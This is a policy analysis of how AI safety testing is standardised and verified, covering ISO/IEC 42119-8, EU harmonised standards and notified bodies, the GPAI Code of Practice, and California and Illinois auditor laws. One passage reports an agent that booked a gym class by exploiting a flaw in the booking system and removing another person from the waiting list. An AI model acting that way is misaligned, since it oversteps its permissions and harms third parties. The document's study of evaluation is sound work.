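IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced in April that Singapore had "put forward a new international standard", when work on it was already well under way. Voting on the proposal had closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS. The project began on 12 September, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. A joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, is responsible for drafting the standard.

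In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means newly registered, but also reported that a working group had prepared a draft. ISO named no editor and gave no expected publication date. It classed the document as a Technical Specification, which is easier to approve than the full international standard that Singapore's announcement described.

An ISO/IEC document usually moves from a working draft (stage 20) to a committee draft (stage 30), on which countries comment. A full international standard then goes to an enquiry vote (stage 40) open to every national member. A Technical Specification can skip that vote, but the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rules, require approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote. If 30 vote, 11 can block it.

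The Directives also require the committee to seek consensus, defined as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important issues from any major interest. This gives drafters a reason to avoid disputes they don't have to settle. Countries disagree about what counts as hateful or defamatory, for example, so a text that requires evaluators to define harmful content themselves will pass more easily than one that includes a definition.

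Singapore has one vote and no veto. Because it didn't use the PAS route open to Appia, other countries can rewrite its ideas.

ISO/IEC 25590, a related project on the quality of generative AI's output, gives some idea of how long ISO/IEC 42119-8 might take. It went to its first ballot on 11 November 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590*. In June 2026, 19 months later, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. At that pace, ISO/IEC 42119-8 would reach the committee stage in late 2026 and publication no earlier than 2027.

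### Two US sources of draft standards

NIST tries to shorten the early stages with "zero drafts". It gathers comments, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a private standards body, which can change any of it. One of these drafts covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's role is weaker here than in cryptography, where it can replace parts of an ISO/IEC standard for US government purposes.

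NIST also runs the NIST AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that work on measuring AI. It was the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026. Its members can contribute expertise, but a standard still needs approval from a body with formal voting rules.

INCITS is one such body. It develops US standards under accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and organises US participation in JTC 1. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced in June that INCITS had begun a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose models, including their potential to help with cyberattacks and biological threats. The project, INCITS 594202x, covers the whole process of managing these risks, so it may not produce a test like HelpCheck.

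ANSI did not name the project's proposer or members. It invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. Its announcement quotes Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. ANSI also chose him to moderate a July session on the subject, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

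The Forum's members already have safety frameworks, which describe what the companies will do if a model becomes dangerous. ANSI doesn't say whether the INCITS project will build on them. Starting from those frameworks would save time and draw on the companies' experience. But if the drafters turned them into requirements as they stand, the companies would comply without changing anything. Outsiders should look for requirements that at least one large developer does not yet meet.

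### What certificates exist

Companies can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

Cedars Digital, a Singapore company that sells carbon-tracking software, announced in June that SGS had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001 (Cedars Digital, 2026). Deloitte had advised the company beforehand, so SGS was not certifying its own advice. The certificate is evidence that Cedars Digital has a system for managing AI. It doesn't show how often the software gives a wrong answer, because certification against the standard doesn't cover a model's test results.

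The AI Verify Foundation has also mapped its checklist to ISO/IEC 42001. According to its *Resource Library*, a company can use the AI Verify toolkit to demonstrate alignment with the standard "without onerous cost". That would help a small firm prepare for certification, but the firm would still be making the claim of alignment itself.

Singapore has a separate programme for companies that run tests. The AI Verify Foundation checks each applicant's testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit and reviews the company's finances, track record and capacity, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only specified kinds of testing and does not guarantee that any AI system is safe. The first five firms, announced in October, are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, as reported in AsiaOne's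 *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

This is closer to what a HelpCheck customer needs than a management certificate, but the roles overlap. Resaro is a top-tier member of the Foundation that accredited it, and IMDA says AIDX Tech, Resaro and Vulcan helped develop the Starter Kit. The Foundation earns no fees from approving applicants, so it has less reason to be lenient than AIUC does with its auditors. A buyer in another country might still want a separate accreditation body to check the same firms, especially since the programme expects applicants to commit to doing business in Singapore.

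If SC 42 finishes ISO/IEC 42119-8, the Foundation and accreditation bodies elsewhere could also assess testers against it. They would need more precise criteria than those outlined in the proposal. An assessor can check whether a laboratory recorded its prompts, but "adequate coverage" could mean 50 prompts to one assessor and 5,000 to another.

### What countries gain from an international text

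Singapore invited international comment on its kit, but other governments need not treat it as neutral. An ISO/IEC document would have the support of many national bodies. More than 35 of these bodies, including those of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US, were due at the April meeting in Singapore, with over 250 experts. Few other groups could get these countries to approve the same testing method.

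Agreement on terms would be useful even without a common pass mark. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report by ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, notes that the vocabularies of existing standards only partly overlap, which makes test results hard to compare across borders. It describes an effort to make a test run in Nairobi count for as much as one in New York. An ISO/IEC specification could help by requiring laboratories in both cities to report the same information. A customer in New York would also need a reason to trust the Nairobi laboratory, such as accreditation that both countries recognise.

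Regulators can also cite international standards in law. Europe has its own procedure for this, with different legal effects. But agreement among governments doesn't guarantee good results for the public. In the NIST-commissioned report *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) warns that governments can use technical standards to keep out foreign products. Lane also finds no shared method for measuring whether standards achieve their goals.

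To check whether ISO/IEC 42119-8 makes results more comparable, several laboratories could test the same frozen model before and after they adopt it. If their scores still differed as much as before, the specification would not have helped, even if many countries had approved it.

### Who can afford to read and write it

Anyone can download the Starter Kit, but ISO normally sells its documents. As proposed, ISO/IEC 42119-8 would also rely on ISO/IEC 23282, a document on evaluating language systems, for part of its content, so a laboratory might have to buy both to know what to do. If each cost 159 Swiss francs, like the accreditation standard mentioned earlier, the expense would be trivial for Google but an annoyance for a student or a small charity. More importantly, a journalist who doubts a company's claim to have followed the method would have to pay to check it.

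ISO requires proposers to deal with copyright at the start by confirming on a proposal form that ISO has permission to use any copyrighted text they attach. Singapore could give that permission and keep its own kit free. IMDA could improve public access with little effort by publishing a plain guide to how the kit differs from the final ISO/IEC text, without copying that text.

Helping to write a standard costs much more than buying a copy. Experts join SC 42's work mainly through their national standards bodies, and someone has to pay for their time and travel over several years. A multinational company can ask several national bodies to appoint its staff, while a charity with one employee who understands AI testing may struggle to attend even one country's meetings. MLCommons repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" when inviting its members to contribute.

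MLCommons is an example of the advantage. It says two other parts of the 42119 series now cite its benchmarks, and it is helping to write the part on what makes a good benchmark. Its experience is valuable, but it has an interest in a definition of a good benchmark that AILuminate meets. MLCommons argues that citing open benchmarks lets small companies use the same tests as large ones without depending on anything proprietary. That is only partly true of AILuminate, because its official prompts and evaluator are secret.

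Small states have a similar problem, although Singapore shows that a small country with money and expertise can start an international project. At the April meeting, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, called for AI standards to be representative and inclusive (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*). The hosts organised training for Southeast Asian countries and a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Training helps, but most countries still had no national body at the meeting. Paying for the same experts to attend every meeting for two years would probably give a poor country more influence than a single workshop.

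### Speed against consensus

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, appeared in 2024, and OpenAI withdrew its support in February 2026. ISO/IEC 25590 took about that long to go from its first ballot to a committee draft. If a committee had written the benchmark's 500 problems into a standard at that pace, models might have been trained on the answers before countries finished voting.

Methods become outdated too. ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers systems that take in text and produce text. By October 2026, nine months after the first version of its chatbot kit, Singapore had released another free kit, this one for testing agents. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and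 Microsoft.

Ng gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class that found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only the agent's final message might have recorded a successful booking. SC 42 could extend its scope to agents, but doing so now would probably delay the part that is nearly ready.

ITU's report says that models now change weekly, so annual certificates quickly go stale. The UK government is also concerned that certification of AI assurance could be too static for a fast-changing field, and expensive for small providers, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, a summary by the accountancy body ICAEW.

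As a compromise, SC 42 could set the method and the reporting rules while faster organisations supply the test items. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 already leans this way. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, gives a practical reason for it in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), arguing that standard benchmarks or generic jailbreaks are not enough because a proper test has to suit the application and the tools and data it uses.

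This division would work well for HelpCheck reporting. An international text could require every laboratory to make disclosures like those in OpenAI's playbook, and those disclosures should still make sense when models are much better.

It could also work for statistics if the text gave a formula instead of a fixed number of prompts. To claim with 95% confidence that the harmful rate is below *p*, a laboratory that finds no harmful answers in a random sample needs at least

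*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

prompts. A 1% limit requires 299, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The rule would apply equally to this year's prompts and next year's, and it would stop a laboratory from claiming a rate below 1% after only 50.

The harness is harder to assign because its settings are part of the method but can become outdated as quickly as the prompts. The international text could omit a fixed token limit and adopt OpenAI's advice to report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the token budget runs out. A faster body would then publish suitable settings for each generation of models.

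That body would have a lot of power over the result. Suppose 200 of HelpCheck's 1,000 prompts are hard, and Larch's chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of them and 0.25% of the rest. It gives 10 harmful answers, or 1.0%, and narrowly fails. If the body replaced the hard prompts with ordinary ones, the expected rate would fall to 0.25% and the chatbot would pass easily, even though the laboratory had followed the same international method both times.

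The method should therefore require whoever maintains the prompts to publish how scores on the old and new prompt sets compare, and to explain any change in difficulty. SC 42 could also bar developers from controlling the prompts used to test their own products. These rules would take time to negotiate, but they would not need rewriting every time a model learned to pass the test.

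## European harmonised standards and notified bodies

A company can ignore an ISO/IEC document unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The European Union lets developers use standards from private organisations to show that they comply with the law. Its AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that sort job applicants, identify faces in a crowd or help to run a medical device. The Act requires these systems to be accurate and robust and to let people oversee them, but it gives no error limits or test methods. Developers are supposed to find these details in harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

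### How a private text gains legal force

The EU has made product law in this way since 1985. The European Commission described the steps for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks a recognised standards body for standards on particular articles of the law. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies.
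2. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers, but they neither draft nor vote.
3. The draft goes out for an "enquiry", in which anyone may comment. The national members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the final text against the law. If satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

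From then on, a system that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A developer may ignore the standard, but must then prove by other means that its system complies.

Only one AI standard, EN 18286, has reached this point. It sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). If Alder, the invented maker of a hiring tool, follows EN 18286, the presumption covers its procedures but not the accuracy of the tool's scores.

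The Commission had also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, for the same purpose, but decided against it, partly because ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be a company's own, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. JTC 21 has nevertheless agreed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Buyers could easily confuse it with a harmonised standard, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption of conformity.

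### Who owns the text and who can change it

Experts who help write a standard assign CEN-CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standard. They may keep using their own material if this doesn't interfere with exploiting the standard.

The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, which leaves the standard without legal effect. Unlike NIST with the cryptographic standard, it may not rewrite a technical clause. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament may lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. CEN-CENELEC would still own and sell the standard after a withdrawal, but following it would no longer bring a presumption of conformity.

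The Commission's strongest power is to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Article 41 of the AI Act allows this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use the power, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It might also publish guidance to fill gaps. The threat of common specifications should make CEN-CENELEC take the Commission's objections seriously, but only if the Commission has enough experts to write a replacement. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts.

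### How the high-risk rules slipped to 2027 and 2028

JTC 21 began work in 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. The Commission's first request, in 2023, gave the standards bodies until 30 April 2025. That would have left companies more than a year to prepare before most of the high-risk rules applied, on 2 August 2026.

By February 2025 the Commission's review had found problems with the drafts' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. That year the Commission replaced its request with one based on the final Act. In September ETUC reported that JTC 21 had to work through more than 1,300 comments on the risk management draft and more than 1,100 on the quality management draft.

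CEN-CENELEC then changed its procedure so that it can publish a delayed standard without the final vote if the enquiry on the draft is favourable. It leaves any comments from the enquiry for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. The change saves time, but if a charity finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard may gain legal force before the flaw is corrected.

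Most of the other standards that companies need are still drafts:

- **Risk management.** The draft went out for enquiry in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records.
- **Logging, transparency and human oversight.** iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the draft went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the date due. It lists publication for 30 May 2027.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** JTC 21 separated this from the previous draft in 2025 because it was less advanced.
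- **Data quality and bias.** ETUC described the work on both as well advanced in September 2025.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, but these totals include standards on subjects the Commission did not request, such as the skills of professional AI ethicists. The draft on accuracy and robustness would be the most relevant to safety evaluations.

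The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

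The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. If the standard on logging and oversight appears on 30 May 2027 and takes as long to reach the Journal, companies will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Commission's request to CEN-CENELEC covers high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties that began on 2 August 2025, and they can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code with many outside participants. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al.) sets out the safety and security commitments, which apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable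 models.

The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The Commission has judged it adequate, but signing it gives no presumption of conformity, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has obeyed the law.

Signatories agree to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. They run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They then send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report that includes:

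- all the results needed to understand the model's systemic risks
- how they ran and scored each test
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to estimate reliably how often a model fails. If a chatbot gives harmful answers 2% of the time, five random answers will all be harmless about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

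The Code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the model before release, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer searched early but could not find qualified evaluators. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need this last version because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability. The exception for similarly safe models also applies after release.

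Evaluators get some protection in return. A developer may not train on their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It also promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions. The training ban would help protect held-out prompts like HelpCheck's.

The Code does not require a specific test or set a common pass mark. Each signatory defines its own measurable risk levels, decides which are acceptable and explains its reasoning to the AI Office. Two developers could therefore run HelpCheck in the same way, get the same score and reach different decisions about release.

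### Which systems need a notified body

Some high-risk systems must be approved before sale by a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products under a particular law. Each country appoints a notifying authority, which checks applicants' competence and independence and reports the successful ones to the Commission and the other countries. Countries have wide discretion in choosing this authority. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commissioner of Communications in Cyprus is both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale.

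| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education and other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | The developer |
| High-risk biometric systems | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires; self-assessment that relies on product standards must also use standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements |

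Alder can therefore assess its own hiring tool without an outside test, sign a declaration that the tool complies and add the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity. An authority can investigate later, but by then the tool may have rejected thousands of applicants.

The late standards also affect who needs a certificate. A biometrics company can avoid assessment by a notified body only by applying a full set of standards, and so far the Official Journal lists only the one on quality management. Unless the rest are listed by December 2027 or the Commission adopts common specifications, every such company will need a notified body.

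To prevent a similar shortage for products, the Omnibus lets bodies already notified under product laws assess the AI inside those products, provided an authority has already checked certain aspects of their competence and independence. This arrangement lasts for 18 months from July 2026, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

A developer normally chooses and pays its notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in cryptographic testing. The Omnibus changes this for some systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible, and the Commission hires a notified body to act on its behalf. The developer still pays, but the body answers to the Commission, which can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly.

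### BSI's pilot before designation

BSI, the British standards body, launched three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026, the day EN 18286 gained legal force. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that one follows the AI Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems. BSI reviews the developer's technical documents and quality management system and, where relevant, the model's capabilities and data.

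Suppose a company sells software that picks out banned visitors from a stadium crowd. It can pay BSI for this review now, but BSI is still working towards designation as a notified body and offers the service as a pilot. The review would help the company find gaps before a formal assessment. A good result would not give the company the certificate it needs to sell the software after the new rules apply, even if BSI had examined the same documents in the same way, because only a designated body can legally issue that certificate.

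Accreditation alone doesn't confer this power either. The German testing company DEKRA announced in March, in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* (2026), that it was the first body accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch Accreditation Council had confirmed its competence, but by October DEKRA had not announced that a notifying authority had designated it.

BSI's other schemes are commercial and do not lead to approval under the AI Act. One tests finished chatbots and similar applications for accuracy, toxic language and other properties, and produces a report. The other examines how a company manages an AI product's risks, using guidance from NIST and ISO/IEC. Companies that pass get a certificate and may use the BSI Mark of Trust. A customer could mistake that mark for evidence of legal compliance, particularly since BSI also helps write standards and sells copies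 of them. Like Nemko at Appia, BSI would gain work from stricter rules on assessment, so outsiders should be able to see what its experts propose in committee.

### Access to the standards

Public.Resource.Org, a US nonprofit that puts laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused. In March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in reading them required the Commission to release them.

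The Commission now accepts this duty, but only for standards whose references are in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. If Alder disclosed its procedures, a rejected job applicant could compare them with the standard without buying a copy. The judgment concerned access to documents and did not abolish the standards bodies' copyright.

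Standards bodies object that free access would reduce the sales income that helps to fund their work. ISO and IEC have since brought a case against the Commission in the EU's General Court over the release of standards containing their material. Someone does have to pay for staff and meetings, but the public must be able to read its own laws, and governments could replace the lost income. The EU already gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to four groups that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work of all kinds.

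The Court did not decide whether the public may also see how committees reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points this out in a letter about JTC 21, whose minutes and membership are not public. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

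### Value judgements in a private committee

If the stadium's software scanned 50,000 people at each match and wrongly flagged one innocent visitor in 1,000, security staff would stop about 50 innocent people per match. A stricter setting that flagged one in 10,000 would reduce this to about five, but would probably miss more of the banned visitors. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but how many innocent people it is acceptable to stop is a political question. If a harmonised standard sets the limit, a private committee will make that political decision.

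Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI laws on both sides of the Atlantic leave the meaning of terms such as accuracy and fairness largely to bodies that have yet to produce suitable requirements. The committee's task is harder because, under the Commission's checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and use reproducible tests, but also avoid interpreting the law. If the committee sets an error limit, it interprets what the AI Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If it leaves the limit out, each developer has to choose one.

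Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate the process. It wants JTC 21 to publish its experts' affiliations, its minutes and the names of consultants' clients. The Commission replies that technical standards need people with industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cites an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

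Writing standards does require expertise, and few parliamentary staff could write a sound method for measuring false matches in a crowd. Other interests also have some influence. A small-business group leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC says its experts contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

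But a head count shows little about who has time to draft clauses and attend every meeting. Outsiders cannot check the balance, because even the Commission sees only which national body appointed each expert. Lawmakers could decide the political question themselves by setting limits on the most consequential errors, and ask JTC 21 only how to measure those errors. Lawmakers would then have to defend the limits in public and update them as the technology improved.

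## State licensing of verifiers: California and Illinois

California has started by regulating AI auditors, whereas the EU regulates AI products and leaves the details of testing to a standards committee. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors that leave most of the technical standard undecided. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets them apply for a further title, "independent verification organization" (IVO). Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor. Illinois took the opposite approach in July with SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an annual audit but does not license the auditors.

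### Who has to register in California

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

Many evaluations don't meet that definition. If a retailer pays a laboratory to run HelpCheck on Larch's chatbot, the laboratory probably doesn't have to register, because no state law requires a HelpCheck score. But an earlier California law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Larch committed in its framework to a HelpCheck test before every release, a firm that checked whether Larch had kept that commitment would probably be conducting a covered audit.

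According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, auditors must send the agency a list of their accreditations and the laws they audit against, a description of their services, and an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, such as those of ISO and NIST. These requirements do not test whether an auditor can recognise a dangerous chatbot.

The rules on independence are more specific. According to Mondaq and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not:

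- take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- evaluate its own earlier work
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit
- seek or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit.

The 12-month rule would keep Larch's former head of safety testing from auditing those tests for a year, but a former Larch salesperson could start at once. The digest mentions no waiting period for auditors who want to work for a company they have audited, so an auditor might sign a favourable report on Larch and ask it for a job days later.

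Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed its own internal safety standards. The auditor signs a statement that the audit complied with the law, gives the report to the developer, and keeps a copy with the supporting documents for at least ten years, which could matter if a model does harm long after the audit. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the state Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own state board investigates complaints against them.

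Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a draft of AB 1405 as premature. She warned, according to Citizen Portal, that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Customers could indeed mistake registration for proof of quality, especially since auditors must display their registration number in advertisements. But without a registry, the state would struggle to find dishonest auditors and stop them from working.

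### How an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author. An auditor applying to become an IVO must send the agency its qualifications, evidence that it meets the criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. It does not have to submit a safety plan for any particular developer.

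The agency decides who qualifies and must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks and identify suitable measures, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge a developer market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.

The law sets no required test or pass mark. The agency must consider existing standards and set up working groups to help identify suitable ones. Those groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer and labour organisations, among others, "as appropriate", so AI companies have a more secure role than the public in shaping the criteria for their own verifiers.

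Each IVO can keep its methods proprietary, but it must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes any changes to its application. It may redact trade secrets if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. So unless the agency adds a stricter rule, an IVO could replace its judge model a week after approval and not report the change for a year.

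The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These procedures must take into account failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. An IVO that let HelpCheck's hidden prompts leak could lose its designation. SB 813 does not specify whether developers could still rely on that IVO's earlier audits.

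The legal benefit to a developer is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's summary calls the meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. If an audit found a fault and Larch ignored it, the audit could help the person suing. The provision depends on the standard and doesn't mention IVOs, so an audit by an IVO's own new method might not count unless the agency had identified that method as a standard.

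Earlier drafts went further. One would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Another provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", a California State Assembly analysis shows. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version that would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour. Without that presumption, developers have less reason to pay for an audit, but a bad audit is less likely to protect them from a justified lawsuit.

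### Illinois requires the audit

SB 315 requires large frontier developers, which build the most capable models, to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law does not name a body to approve auditors.

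Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the law includes rules on access to audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and update it every year. The audit therefore seems to measure a developer mainly against its own framework.

That could reward vague promises. If Larch promises to "run appropriate tests" before each release, an auditor can do little more than confirm that it ran some. If a competitor promises not to release any model that fails HelpCheck, the auditor can find that it broke that promise. The competitor has the better policy but is more likely to fail the audit. Because the frameworks are public, customers could at least compare what the two companies promised.

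| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Who approves the auditor? | The agency registers it | The agency designates it as an IVO | No named body |
| What is the audit measured against? | State law and the controls needed to comply with it | The IVO's methods and standards the agency identifies | Apparently the developer's own framework |
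| When does the main duty begin? | January 2029 for auditors | No duty to become an IVO | 2028 for developers |

A developer covered by the Illinois law could hire a Californian IVO, which would give the IVO steady work and Illinois a vetted auditor, but neither state requires this. Connecticut took a third approach in May, when it created a pilot programme in which up to five IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets.

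### One chatbot and two verifiers

Suppose Larch publishes a framework in which it promises that its chatbot will give harmful help on fewer than 1% of dangerous requests. Larch can hire either of two hypothetical IVOs, Birch or Rowan, to check this.

Birch makes 1,000 dangerous requests, once each, and gets six harmful answers. The rate is 0.6%, so Larch passes. Rowan assumes that a criminal would not give up after one refusal. Its simulated user rephrases each refused request up to four times, and Rowan counts a failure if any of the five attempts gets harmful help. If every attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of success, the failure rate would be

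1 − 0.994⁵ ≈ 3.0%,

and Larch would fail. The real rate could be lower, because a chatbot that refuses a request once may refuse every version of it. It could also be much higher if Rowan learns from each refusal, as PRISM Eval's tool did in its study for MLCommons.

Neither IVO has made a mistake. Larch's promise doesn't specify how many times a user may ask, and nothing in SB 813 prevents the agency from designating both IVOs.

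In this example, competition could improve methods. Rowan designed a more realistic test because it hoped to win customers, and it might not have done so if the state had written Birch's method into law. Two verifiers that use different methods are also less likely to miss the same fault.

But Rowan will win customers only if somebody rewards Larch for passing the harder test. Suppose Larch would have to spend $2 million improving its chatbot to pass. If its customers accept either audit, Larch will hire Birch and save the money, and Rowan will have to relax its test or find other work. Now suppose an insurer has found that chatbots verified by Birch lead to more claims, and would charge Larch an extra $3 million a year if it hired Birch. Larch would then save $1 million in the first year by improving the chatbot and hiring Rowan.

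For this to work, the insurer needs enough claims to compare the two IVOs. It could plausibly get enough for mistaken refunds or leaked customer records. But catastrophes are so rare that an insurer might never learn which IVO was better at preventing them, so competition is least likely to improve tests for the risks that the Illinois law covers.

Finance offers some evidence that developers would choose the most lenient IVO. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Government designation, which IVOs will also have, did not make those agencies' ratings reliable.

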